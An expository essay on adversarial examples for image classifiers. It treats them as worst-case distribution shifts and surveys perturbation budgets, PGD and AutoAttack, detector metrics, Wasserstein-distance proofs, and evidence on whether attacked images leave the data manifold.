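# Adversarial examples as worst-case out-of-distribution inputs, and adaptive attacks on detectors that read hidden layers

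## Classifiers, small perturbations and detectors: the background

An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately changed slightly so that a trained model gets it wrong. The input is usually a photograph. A person sees little or no difference between the original and the changed copy, but an image classifier that labelled the original correctly gives the copy a different label, often with high confidence. Speech, malware and language models have the same weakness, but *Adversarial Examples* (Serban, Poll and Visser, 2018) found that most publications deal with object recognition, and nearly all the controlled evidence concerns image classifiers.

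Researchers have tried two broad remedies. One is to train a classifier that labels the changed copy correctly. The other is to leave the classifier alone and add a detector, a test that rejects suspicious inputs. Many detectors examine the values computed in the network's hidden layers rather than the image itself, on the theory that an attacked photograph should stand out in those values even if it looks ordinary to a person.

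### The classifier and its hidden layers

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class scores. CIFAR-10, a dataset used in most experiments on this subject, consists of 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels, each showing one of ten kinds of object, such as a truck or an airplane. Every pixel has a red, a green and a blue value, so the classifier takes 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers as input and computes ten class scores.

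A neural network does this in stages, called layers. Each layer takes the vector that the previous layer produced, multiplies it by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants and applies a simple non-linear function to every entry:

$$h_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(A_i h_{i-1} + b_i), \qquad h_0 = x$$

Here $x$ is the image, $A_i$ and $b_i$ are the weights and constants of layer $i$, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The vector $h_i$ is the hidden representation of the image at layer $i$. The last layer produces one raw score per class (the logits), and softmax converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The predicted label is the class with the largest of these numbers. Every image therefore produces a series of vectors, and a detector can use any of them.

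Training adjusts the weights to reduce a loss, a single number that measures how badly the scores fit the correct label. To do this, the training program computes the gradient of the loss, which shows how the loss would change with a small increase in each weight. The gradient can also be computed with respect to the pixels, with the weights held fixed. Most attacks start from this second gradient, which shows whether a small increase in each of the 3,072 pixel values would raise or lower the loss.

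### Training distribution, out-of-distribution inputs, adversarial examples

The training distribution is the probability distribution that generated the training images, which for a CIFAR-10 classifier are small photographs of ten kinds of object. Machine learning normally assumes that test images are drawn independently from the same distribution. Accuracy on a test set is a fair forecast of accuracy in use only if this assumption holds.

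The survey *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) defines test data as out-of-distribution (OOD) when the joint distribution of inputs and labels differs from the one in training, and it separates two types of shift. Under covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between input and label stays the same. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a vision model trained on daytime images and then deployed at night, where brightness and contrast differ but the correct label for a truck does not. Under semantic shift, the labels themselves change. For example, if someone gives a CIFAR-10 classifier a picture of something outside its ten classes, every label it can choose is wrong.

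Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy gave the standard illustration of an adversarial example in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). They took an image that the classifier GoogLeNet had labelled correctly and shifted each pixel value by about the smallest step that an 8-bit image file can record. In the version that *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) reprints, the label changes from "panda" to "gibbon", although the image still plainly shows a panda.

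*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) lists adversarial examples as covariate shift, alongside changes of style and domain. They fit the definition, since the pixels change and the correct label does not. They differ greatly from a shift such as nightfall, however, because an attacker deliberately searches for the classifier's weaknesses. Serban and colleagues add that the common techniques for reducing covariate shift in neural networks do not help against adversarial examples.

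### The perturbation budget

If an attacker could change an image without limit, they could replace the panda with a gibbon, and the classifier would be right to change its answer. Experiments therefore fix a perturbation budget, written ε, which is the largest change allowed. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, state the usual definition: given an image $x$ that the classifier labels correctly, an adversarial example is any valid image $z$ within distance ε of $x$ that gets a different label. (Some older definitions ask for the smallest change that works. A fixed budget makes it easier to compare defences.)

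The distance needs a measure, and two norms dominate.

The maximum norm, $L_\infty$, is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ordinary image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and researchers usually rescale this range to run from 0 to 1, so a change of 8 levels becomes 8/255, or about 0.031. This is the usual limit on CIFAR-10. It lets a red value of 120 end up anywhere from 112 to 128, and all 3,072 values in the image can change by up to 8 levels at once.

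The Euclidean norm, $L_2$, is the length of the change as a vector, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences. The usual CIFAR-10 budget is 0.5, with values on a 0 to 1 scale. An attacker can use all of it on one value, moving that value halfway across its range, or spread it evenly, moving each value by only about 2.3 levels out of 255. For comparison, an attack that changes every value by the full 8/255 has a Euclidean length of about 1.74. The two budgets permit different attacks, so robustness under one is weak evidence of robustness under the other.

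Changes this small can matter because there are so many of them. Goodfellow and colleagues worked this out for a single weighted sum. If the sum has $n$ inputs and the weights have average size $m$, an attacker who moves every input by $\epsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign increases the total by $\epsilon m n$. With 3,072 inputs and $\epsilon = 8/255$, the total rises by about $96m$, although each pixel value moves by only about 3% of its range.

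A budget only approximates the condition that a person sees the same thing, and the approximation can be poor. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, point to an earlier defence that claimed 70% accuracy at a maximum-norm budget of 0.7. That claim cannot have been right, because anyone allowed to change every pixel value by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey square, which no classifier could label. Serban and colleagues doubt that small budgets deserve so much attention, because in most deployments no person is looking at the inputs and a real attacker has no need to be subtle. This is a fair objection to security claims, but in experiments the small budget is there to keep the original label correct, so that a changed prediction counts as a mistake.

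### Projected gradient descent and AutoAttack

The simplest gradient attack takes a single step. It uses the sign of the gradient to move each pixel value by the full ε in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues called this the fast gradient sign method. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that they designed it for speed and that it does not find the best perturbation available.

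Projected gradient descent (PGD), the standard attack, takes many smaller steps:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\left(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\right)\right)$$

$L$ is the loss, θ the weights, $y$ the correct label and α the step size. Π is projection, which moves the image back to the nearest point that the budget permits. For the maximum norm, this means clipping each value to its allowed range. Suppose a red value is 120 in the original image, the budget is 8 and the step size is 2. PGD begins at a random point inside the budget, say 117. If the gradient keeps pointing upwards, the value climbs through 119, 121, 123, 125 and 127. The next step would take it to 129, so it is clipped to 128. PGD updates every other value in the same way at the same time, recomputing the gradient at each step. To force a particular wrong label, the attacker instead takes steps that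 reduce the loss for that label.

A classifier's accuracy under attack depends on how strong the attack is. Mądry and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on attacked images, a defence called adversarial training, and then attacked it with a budget of 8/255. It labelled 87.3% of clean images correctly. Its accuracy fell to 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under PGD with 7 steps, and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Robust accuracy is the share of images still labelled correctly under the strongest attack within the budget. In practice nobody knows the strongest attack, so every measured value is an upper limit that a better attack may lower.

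Mądry and colleagues had some reason to think PGD had brought their model close to the lowest accuracy an attack could reach. They restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, so they conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would do much better. This has held up fairly well for their own model, whose accuracy Croce and Hein later reduced to 44.04%. Plain PGD can fail badly against other defences. On one CIFAR-10 model that Croce and Hein examined, the classifier's scores were so extreme that the computer rounded the gradient to exactly zero for almost every pixel value, which left PGD with no direction to follow. This is gradient masking, where a defence makes the gradients useless without removing the adversarial examples. An improved PGD with the usual loss left that model with 79.67% accuracy, while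 a broader set of attacks reduced it to 40.22%.

That broader set is AutoAttack, Croce and Hein's package of four attacks with fixed settings. Two are self-adjusting versions of PGD, one searches for the smallest successful change, and one uses no gradients. AutoAttack counts the classifier as fooled on an image if any of the four succeeds. Across 49 defended models, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported in all but one case, and the drop exceeded ten percentage points in 13 cases. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, reports AutoAttack results for every defence model it covers, which numbered more than 120 by the time of *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022). Croce and Hein call AutoAttack a minimal test. It also targets only the classifier's label, so it doesn't test whether an attack can evade a detector.

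### How to count a detector's mistakes

A detector computes a score for each input and rejects the input if the score is above a threshold. Almost any quantity can serve as the basis for the score. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) used the probability that the classifier gives to its top class, and treated a low probability as suspicious. This probability is misleading if read literally, since the paper's handwritten-digit classifier gave random noise an average of 91%. But it tends to be even higher for ordinary images, and that difference is enough for detection.

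Suppose a detector scores 100 clean and 100 attacked images, and rejects those with a high score. The numbers are invented.

| Detector score | Clean images | Attacked, classifier fooled | Attacked, classifier still right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (accepted) | 70 | 8 | 2 |
| Middle (accepted) | 25 | 17 | 3 |
| High (rejected) | 5 | 65 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 90 | 10 |

The false positive rate is the share of clean images that the detector wrongly rejects, here 5%. The undetected rate is the share of attacked images that both fool the classifier and pass the detector, here 8 + 17 = 25 out of 100. The five attacked images that passed the detector without fooling the classifier do not count toward the undetected rate.

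Moving the threshold lowers one error rate and raises the other. If the detector also rejects the middle band, the undetected rate falls to 8% and the false positive rate rises to 30%. To avoid picking a threshold, many papers report the AUROC, the area under the curve that plots the share of attacked images caught against the false positive rate. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain it more intuitively as the probability that a random attacked image scores higher than a random clean one. Random guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect detector gives 1. The table contains 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of an attacked and a clean image. The attacked image is in the higher band in 8,050 of them, and the two tie in 1,550. Counting each tie as half gives an AUROC of 0.88.

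Despite its AUROC of 0.88, this detector misses a quarter of the attacks at a 5% false positive rate. If only one image in a thousand were attacked, the same threshold would produce about 50 false alarms for at most one detected attack. Hendrycks and Gimpel warn that AUROC is not ideal when the two groups differ greatly in size.

### What the attacker knows

All of these error rates depend on who made the attacked images. A threat model specifies what the attacker knows and how far they may change the input. When there is a detector, *Adversarial Example Detection for DNN Models* (Aldahdooh, Hamidouche and colleagues, 2021) separates what the attacker knows about the classifier from what they know about the detector. For the classifier, a white-box attacker has the weights and can compute gradients, while a black-box attacker can only submit inputs and observe outputs.

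In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) distinguish three levels of knowledge an attacker may have about a detector. A zero-knowledge attacker does not know that there is a detector, and runs PGD or a similar attack against the classifier alone. A limited-knowledge attacker knows the detector's type and training procedure but has no copy of it. This attacker can train a substitute on similar data and attack that, since adversarial examples made for one model often work on another. A perfect-knowledge attacker also has the detector's parameters, and can search for an image that both fools the classifier and passes the detector.

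An adaptive attack is one designed with knowledge of the defence. An attacker can have complete access to the classifier and still know nothing of the detector, so calling an experiment "white-box" does not mean that anyone tried to evade the detector. Carlini and Wagner treat the zero-knowledge test, in which the attacker is unaware of the detector, as the easiest of the three and one that any detector worth considering should pass.

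Grosse, Manoharan and colleagues (2017) argued in *On the (Statistical) Detection of Adversarial Examples* that adversarial examples must, by definition, differ statistically from the data on which a model does well, and that a defender can exploit the difference. Whether they are right depends on three questions. In what exact sense is an adversarial example out-of-distribution, and does that give any reason to expect it to be distinguishable in the hidden layers? How much of a detector's success remains once the attacker knows how the detector works? And if an attack fools both a strong classifier and a strong detector, must it have changed the image so much that a person would also choose the attacker's label?

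## In what sense an adversarial example is a worst-case out-of-distribution input

An attack on a classifier changes photographs one at a time, but a set of attacked photographs is also a sample from a shifted distribution, much as photographs taken after nightfall are. If an attacker makes the most damaging allowed change to every photograph, the classifier's average loss exactly equals its average loss on the worst distribution within a certain distance of the original one. A perfect attacker would therefore produce the most damaging distribution shift possible within that distance.

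The study of worst-case distributions predates adversarial examples. In *Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann (2024) survey research on finding decisions that perform best under the worst distribution in a specified set. They trace it to Herbert Scarf's 1958 study of a newsvendor who knows only the mean and variance of demand. For adversarial examples, the set contains every distribution within infinity-Wasserstein distance ε of the data distribution.

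### The infinity-Wasserstein distance

Think of a distribution $P$ over images as a heap of sand, with more sand where images are more likely. To turn $P$ into another distribution $Q$, someone has to move the grains. A transport plan (mathematicians say "coupling") specifies where every grain goes. The infinity-Wasserstein distance is the longest distance that any grain travels under the best plan:

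$$W_\infty(P,Q) = \inf_{\pi \in \Pi(P,Q)} \; \operatorname*{ess\,sup}_{(x,x') \sim \pi} \; d(x,x')$$

Here $\Pi(P,Q)$ is the set of all transport plans, $d$ is the norm used for the perturbation budget, and "ess sup" means the largest value, ignoring cases of probability zero. If the distance is 8/255 in the maximum norm, a transport plan can turn $P$ into $Q$ without changing any pixel value in any image by more than 8 levels.

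Each image keeps its label when it moves. *Better Safe Than Sorry* (Tao, Feng and colleagues, 2021) enforces this by making the distance between images with different labels infinite. Oddly, this puts a population with slightly more trucks and slightly fewer airplanes infinitely far from the original, because matching the two would require changing some labels from airplane to truck.

### The identity and its proof

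In the notation of the previous section, where $L(\theta, x, y)$ is the loss of a classifier with weights θ on image $x$ with label $y$, the identity is:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim P}\left[\sup_{d(x,x')\le\epsilon} L(\theta,x',y)\right] \;=\; \sup_{Q:\,W_\infty(P,Q)\le\epsilon} \mathbb{E}_{(x',y)\sim Q}\left[L(\theta,x',y)\right]$$

The attacker on the left perturbs images one by one, while the attacker on the right picks a whole distribution. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, call these a data-perturbing and a distribution-perturbing adversary, and prove that they cause the same loss. Both directions of the proof are short.

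*The right side is at least as large as the left.* For each image $x$ with label $y$, let $x^*$ be the image within the budget that has the highest loss, and let $Q^*$ be the distribution of these images. Moving every $x$ to its $x^*$ is a transport plan in which nothing travels further than ε, so $Q^*$ is one of the distributions allowed on the right. The expected loss under $Q^*$ equals the left side.

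*The left side is at least as large as the right.* If $Q$ is within distance ε of $P$, some transport plan pairs each image $x'$ from $Q$ with an image $x$ from $P$ that has the same label and is at most ε away. The loss at $x'$ cannot exceed the highest loss within ε of $x$. Averaging over the pairs shows that the expected loss under every allowed $Q$, including the worst, is at most the left side.

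The argument omits two technical points. In the first direction, a worst image $x^*$ has to exist for every $x$. In the second, the distance is an infimum, so there may at first only be plans whose longest move is slightly more than ε. Khim and Loh (2019), in *Adversarial risk bounds via function transformation*, handle the first point by assuming that the loss is continuous or takes finitely many values, and the second by taking the limit of a sequence of plans. Pydi and Jog (2022), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Risk*, assume only that the loss is Lebesgue measurable in the pixel values, a much weaker condition. Some condition is necessary because the worst-case loss may otherwise have no well-defined average. Ordinary classifiers meet Khim and Loh's condition, since the usual training loss of a ReLU network is continuous and a loss that only counts mistakes takes two values.

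When the loss counts mistakes, the left side is one minus the robust accuracy, and the right side is the highest error rate on any distribution within ε. For example, Croce and Hein measured 44.04% accuracy for Mądry and colleagues' model on attacked images that form a dataset within 8/255 of the clean test set. A stronger attack would produce a dataset within the same distance on which the model's accuracy is lower.

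### Why the distance has to be the infinity version

Most work on worst-case distributions limits other Wasserstein distances, which average over the moves rather than taking the longest one. The simplest, $W_1$, is the average distance the sand travels.

A toy example with invented numbers shows how the worst-case error rate depends on whether the attacker's budget limits each image's move or only the average move. Four truck images sit at positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a line, each with probability 1/4, and the classifier mislabels anything at or below 1.5, so it already gets the first image wrong. With a budget of 0.6 per image, an attacker can push the second image from 2 to 1.5 but cannot push the third or fourth far enough, so the worst error rate is 50%. If 0.6 limits only the average move, the attacker can push the second image by 0.5 and the third by 1.5, which averages 0.5 over the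 four images. The remaining 0.1 is enough to move 16% of the fourth image's probability across the boundary, which raises the error rate to 79%.

Khim and Loh, as well as Pydi and Jog, prove the general result that an attacker with an averaged budget of ε can always do at least as much damage as one with a budget of ε per image. *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks* adopts averaged budgets as a threat model in place of the uniform bound on every input. Staib and Jegelka, in *Distributionally Robust Deep Learning as a Generalization of Adversarial Training*, also treat the usual attack as a special case of a broader family. These threat models are reasonable, but they do not describe adversarial examples in the usual sense, where every image must stay within ε of its original.

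For problems with two classes, Pydi and Jog's 2022 paper contains a further result. In everything so far, the attacker reacts to a given classifier. Pydi and Jog treat the attacker and the classifier as players in a zero-sum game, and show that there is a pair of shifted distributions, one for each class and each within ε of the original, that is bad for every classifier at once. Even a classifier designed for exactly that pair makes as many mistakes on it as the best robust classifier makes under attack. Against the best possible classifier, then, an attacker who had to announce the shift in advance would lose nothing. (The theorem allows the classifier any decision boundary whatsoever, so it does not apply directly to trained networks, which are usually far from optimal.)

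### The linear case: 0.96 against 0.017

The worst shift can be enormously more damaging than a typical shift of the same size. This is easiest to see for a linear score,

$$s(x) = w^\top x + b,$$

where a positive score means "truck". Khim and Loh show that the worst perturbation lowers a truck's score by exactly ε times the dual norm of the weights. When the budget uses the maximum norm, the dual norm is the sum of the absolute weights.

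Take a CIFAR-10 image with its 3,072 pixel values, let every weight be +0.01 or −0.01, and set the budget to 8/255. As in Goodfellow and colleagues' weighted sum, the attacker sets the direction of every change by the sign of its weight, and the effects add up:

$$3072 \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.96$$

Now suppose that a coin flip decides the direction of each change. Every pixel value still moves by 8 levels, but most of the effects cancel. The average change in the score is zero, and its standard deviation is

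$$\sqrt{3072} \times 0.01 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.017$$

The ratio is √3072, or about 55. It grows with the square root of the number of pixel values, so it is higher for larger images.

If an image of a truck has a score of 0.1, random changes of 8 levels would have to move the score by almost six standard deviations to flip its label. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sums of coin flips, puts the chance of this below one in ten million. Anyone who tested the classifier with random noise would conclude that the image is safe. But an attacker can flip the label by changing each pixel value by one level out of 255, which moves the score by 0.12.

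Here the attacker produces the worst distribution by subtracting one fixed pattern from every truck image and adding the same pattern to every other image, apart from clipping at the ends of the pixel range. This shifts each class as a whole in the direction that the classifier is most sensitive to.

### Errors in random noise

Neural networks are not linear, so this picture may not carry over to them. *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise* (Ford, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) tests whether it does by comparing how often classifiers fail when the image contains random noise with how far the nearest error lies from the clean image, using the same classifiers for both measurements.

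The noise is Gaussian, which means that each pixel value receives an independent random change with standard deviation σ. Suppose that the decision boundary is flat and lies at Euclidean distance $d$ from a clean image. Noise that runs parallel to the boundary has no effect on the label. Only the component perpendicular to it matters, and this component is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however many pixels the image has. The error rate μ is the probability that this number exceeds $d$, so $\mu = \Phi(-d/\sigma)$, where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Solving for the distance gives

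$$d = -\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

With σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, the nearest error is at distance 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. A typical noise vector is far longer because every pixel value adds to its length, which is about σ√n, or 0.1 × √3072 ≈ 5.5 for CIFAR-10. A classifier that is right on 99% of random changes of length 5.5 therefore has an error about 24 times closer, well inside the usual Euclidean budget of 0.5. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only 0.17, which is less than the distance to the nearest error.

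Ford and colleagues checked the formula on networks for CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, which has larger photographs. For each test image, they found the noise level that caused errors 1% of the time and used PGD to search for the nearest error. For both ordinary networks and networks trained on noisy images, most images fell close to the line that the flat-boundary formula predicts. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained CIFAR-10 model deviated the most, and its nearest errors were farther from the images than predicted.

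The fit is rougher for individual images. For one ImageNet picture of a panda, the model labelled 0.1% of noisy copies "miniature poodle". The formula gave a distance of 0.246 to the nearest such error, and PGD found one at 0.189. An attack allowed to cause any wrong label found a different error at 0.024. PGD can miss closer errors, so all the measured distances are upper limits on the distance to the nearest error.

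For noisy images, though not for clean ones, the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits the median distance to the nearest error, whatever the shape of the boundary. If a model misclassifies a fraction $\mu$ of the copies of an image made by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, the median distance from these copies to their nearest errors is at most $-\sigma\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. A flat boundary attains this limit. Ford and colleagues drew 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, attacked each copy with 200 steps of PGD, and found that the five models they examined were close to the limit.

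This leaves little room for improvement without better accuracy in noise. For the median noisy copy at σ = 0.1 to be at least 0.5 from any error, the inequality requires an error rate in that noise below about 3 in 10 million. Real networks have far higher error rates. When Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on images with noise of σ up to 0.15, it reached 99.9% accuracy on noisy training images but 77.5% on noisy test images.

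I find nothing mysterious left to explain about the *distance* of most adversarial examples once the error rates in noise are known.

 

One exception to this match is Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit model, which resists small perturbations well but is no better in noise, because its boundary is far from flat. The comparison is also a quick check on a defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences that rely on gradient masking, such as compressing the image or randomly resizing it, and none improved accuracy in noise.

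### Average scores and the worst case

A classifier's accuracy in noise depends roughly on how much of the space around an image is misclassified, and its robustness to attack depends on how close the nearest misclassified point is. In thousands of dimensions, the set of misclassified points can fill almost none of that space and still come very close to the image.

For this reason, a good average score on an out-of-distribution benchmark does not limit how badly a network can do in the worst case. Ford and colleagues used a benchmark with 15 kinds of corruption, including blur, fog and noise, at five levels of severity. On its CIFAR-10 version, the network trained on random noise had a better overall score than the adversarially trained one, but it did worse against small worst-case perturbations.

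Conversely, robustness to adversarial examples does not imply robustness to other shifts once they are large enough. On the most severe loss of contrast, the adversarially trained network was right 55.3% of the time and the ordinary network 85.7%. This corruption changes many pixel values by far more than 8 levels, so it lies outside the set of distributions that adversarial training prepares for. Within that set, no distribution can cause a higher loss than the worst case.

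Even without an attacker, a distribution shift can reduce accuracy much more than random noise does. Ford and colleagues measured 57% accuracy for an ImageNet network on heavily noisy images. On the public release of the same benchmark, where the noisy images had also been JPEG-compressed, accuracy was 10%. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions. Compression changes pixel values systematically, so its effects may not cancel out as those of independent noise do.

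Probabilistic robustness lies between average-case and worst-case robustness. It requires the label to stay the same under all but a small share ρ of the possible perturbations. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning (2025)* shows that full robustness can reduce accuracy on clean images and require an arbitrarily large number of training examples. For some classes of problem, probabilistic robustness needs no more examples than ordinary learning and sacrifices almost no accuracy, however small ρ is. But it still allows worst-case attacks. In the linear example, the label of the truck with a score of 0.1 meets this requirement for coin-flip changes even at ρ = one in ten million, yet an attacker can still flip it by changing each pixel by one level.

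### What the identity does not cover

The set of distributions within ε is a small neighbourhood of the data. It leaves out nightfall, a new camera that shifts colours strongly, and any picture of something outside the ten classes. "Worst-case out-of-distribution input" therefore means the worst within a stated distance, and robustness at 8/255 gives no assurance about inputs that are strange in other ways. (An attacker can also start from a strange image and perturb it until a detector accepts it as normal, which is a separate kind of attack.)

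The identity also assumes that the original label is correct everywhere within the budget. Pydi and Jog point out that, under this assumption, even a perfect classifier can have a positive error rate under attack. If a truck image and an airplane image are less than 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to the same point between them, and no classifier can give that point both labels. To rule out such errors, the classes must be at least 2ε apart. This is a minor problem for clear photographs at small budgets, but it becomes serious as ε grows.

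Adversarial training uses the empirical distribution of a finite training set as $P$, so it controls the worst distribution near those images, not near the population they came from. Staib and Jegelka noted that it is less clear how to reason about perturbations of unseen test images. In *Provable Robust Overfitting Mitigation in Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) find that even training against a broader Wasserstein set suffers from robust overfitting, where robustness on the training images fails to carry over to new ones. They attribute this to statistical error, the difference between the sample and the population, and enlarge the set of distributions to allow for it.

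The identity concerns whole populations and does not prove that any single attacked image is out-of-distribution, which is its most important limit for anyone building a detector. The original distribution $P$ is itself within ε of $P$, and an ordinary photograph that the classifier gets wrong could be the worst image near some other photograph. An attacker who altered that other photograph to match the misclassified one would have produced an adversarial example that is also a natural image.

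The distance between two distributions does not determine how easy it is to tell them apart. Suppose every pixel value in the original images were even, and an attacker raised one value in each image by one level. The infinity-Wasserstein distance would be only 1/255, yet a detector that looked for odd numbers would catch every attack. If the attacker instead moved each image by the full 8/255 onto another natural image, and the resulting images were distributed like the originals, no detector could do better than guessing. Both cases satisfy the identity, so only measurements can show whether real attacks leave the data distribution in a way that a detector can use.

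## Whether adversarial examples really leave the data distribution

People who call an attacked image out-of-distribution may mean any of four things. The first is that it has low density, meaning that images like it are rare or absent among natural ones. The second is that it lies off the data manifold, the low-dimensional set that natural images supposedly lie on or near. The third is that its hidden representation is unusual, even if its pixels are not. The fourth is that the usual link between features and label is broken, as when a picture of a truck contains patterns that normally accompany airplanes.

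An image can fit one of these descriptions without fitting another. A photograph of a truck on the seabed has very low density, but it shows a possible scene, so it lies on the manifold. Turning one dark pixel white in a truck photograph may move the image off the manifold yet barely change its hidden representation. Whether the link between features and label is broken depends on both the image and its correct label, and a detector receives only the image.

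### Comparing sets of images

Grosse and colleagues reasoned that attacked images cannot have the same distribution as the training data, because the classifier would then label them correctly. The argument holds for images paired with their labels. If a classifier is right on 99% of clean images and on none of the attacked ones, the two sets of image-label pairs must have different distributions. But the argument does not show that the images alone, without their labels, have different distributions.

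Grosse and colleagues therefore tested the inputs alone, using pixel values rather than hidden layers. Their test measures the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between two sets of inputs, $A$ and $B$:

$$\mathrm{MMD}(A, B) = \sup_{f \in \mathcal{F}} \Big[ \operatorname*{mean}_{a \in A} f(a) - \operatorname*{mean}_{b \in B} f(b) \Big]$$

The test averages a function $f$ over each set and takes the difference, using whichever function in the family $\mathcal{F}$ makes the difference largest. Two samples from the same distribution also differ by chance, so the test resamples the data 10,000 times to estimate the size of chance differences. It reports an attack if a difference this large would arise by chance less than 5% of the time.

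The main experiments used MNIST, a dataset of 28 by 28 pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The last column of the table gives the number of attacked images at which all 200 repetitions of the test reported a difference.

| Change to the images | MMD from the original images | Images needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.105 | |
| Attack on a decision tree, about 1 pixel | 0.100 | more than 500 |
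| Saliency-map attack, about 20 pixels | 0.140 | 100 |
| Mirroring | 0.306 | not tested |
| Attack on a linear classifier, ε = 0.25 | 0.524 | 10 |
| Fast gradient sign method, ε = 0.275 | 0.603 | 50 |
| Blurring | 1.021 | not tested |

On a dataset of Android malware and one of medical measurements, 10 to 50 attacked inputs were enough for detection. Testing each class separately halved the number needed to detect the saliency-map attack on MNIST. It also detected the decision-tree attack under one of two ways of grouping the images.

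These results support the low-density claim for the attacks that change many pixels, but the perturbations were large. An ε of 0.275 is almost nine times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. At ε = 0.07, still more than twice that limit, the MMD was 0.281, slightly less than for mirrored digits. Blurring the digits had a larger effect than any of the attacks. The test can therefore detect that a set of images has changed, but it can't determine whether an attack caused the change.

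The test loses power quickly as the set shrinks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack shifts some measurable property of the images by half a standard deviation. At a 5% false positive rate, a test on one image would detect about 13% of attacks. A test on the average of 50 attacked images would detect the same shift 97% of the time, because the average varies only a seventh as much. If only 5 of the 50 images come from the attacker, the detection rate falls to about 10%. Even a successful test does not identify which images were attacked.

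Grosse and colleagues tried the kernel test on single inputs, along with some simple outlier rules, and found that many of these methods failed on high-dimensional data. They then trained the classifier itself to put attacked inputs in an extra class. On MNIST, this caught over 99% of fast-gradient attacks with ε of 0.2 or more, and 84% of saliency-map attacks. But the classifier had been trained on both kinds of attack, and they acknowledge in a footnote that slower, optimisation-based attacks defeat the approach.

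### Measuring the distance from the manifold

If natural images lie exactly on a manifold, every image off it has a density of zero. In images of handwritten characters, for example, some background pixels are always black, so an attack that lightens one produces an image that the original distribution can never generate. But nobody knows where the manifold is for photographs.

Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, avoided this problem by creating a dataset with a known manifold. Their program takes a letter from A to J in one of 1,000 fonts, then shifts, shears, scales and rotates it. The manifold is exactly the set of images the program can produce. They attacked classifiers with a PGD-style attack at a maximum-norm budget of 0.3. For each attacked image, they then searched for the closest image the program could generate from the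 same letter and font.

The closest image was almost always the original one. The distance from the manifold was therefore about equal to the length of the perturbation, so the attack had left the manifold almost at a right angle. The result was the same on EMNIST, a dataset of handwritten characters, where the manifold had to be approximated. The approximation around each test image was the flat surface through that image and its 50 nearest neighbours.

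However, random noise would give nearly the same result. A random direction in $n$ dimensions has on average only a fraction $k/n$ of its squared length inside a given $k$-dimensional surface. The letter images have 784 pixels, and six numbers are enough to describe the shifts, shears, scalings and rotations. Random noise would therefore move an image off the manifold by about 99.6% of the noise's length, or about 97% for the 50-dimensional EMNIST approximation. Almost any small change takes an image off the manifold, including changes that do not affect the predicted label. So Stutz and colleagues' measurements establish that ordinary attacks leave the manifold, but this does not distinguish the attacks from harmless noise.

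Stutz and colleagues also found attacks that stay on the manifold. For each class, they trained a VAE-GAN, a generative network whose encoder compresses an image into a few numbers (here ten) and whose decoder turns them back into an image. The attacker changes these numbers, each by at most 0.3, instead of the pixels, until the decoded image fools the classifier. One attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8, and another removed the collar of a pullover. A decoded image counts as adversarial only if the original label is still the most probable under the true distribution. They relied on the decoder to ensure this, since a decoder trained only on 8s should produce only 8s.

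The decoders were imperfect. Some decoded letters were irregular and not strictly on the manifold, and most of the attacked faces in a dataset of celebrity photographs looked unrealistic. But on the dataset with the known manifold, Stutz and colleagues could attack the exact transformation parameters, and they still found images that fooled the classifier.

To see how these errors relate to ordinary ones, they trained classifiers on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training data, test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks both fell. The relation between the two was clear for the generated letters and for EMNIST, and weaker for pictures of clothing. The success rate of ordinary attacks hardly depended on test error, except in adversarially trained classifiers. On-manifold adversarial examples therefore behave like ordinary errors on natural images, except that an attacker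 has searched for them. A detector that measures distance from the manifold cannot find them, however accurately it does so.

A small pixel budget may rule out many on-manifold adversarial examples, because on-manifold attacks usually change the pixels more than ordinary attacks do. Stutz and colleagues limited the change in the ten numbers, not the pixels, so their results do not show how many of these examples lie within 8/255 of a photograph.

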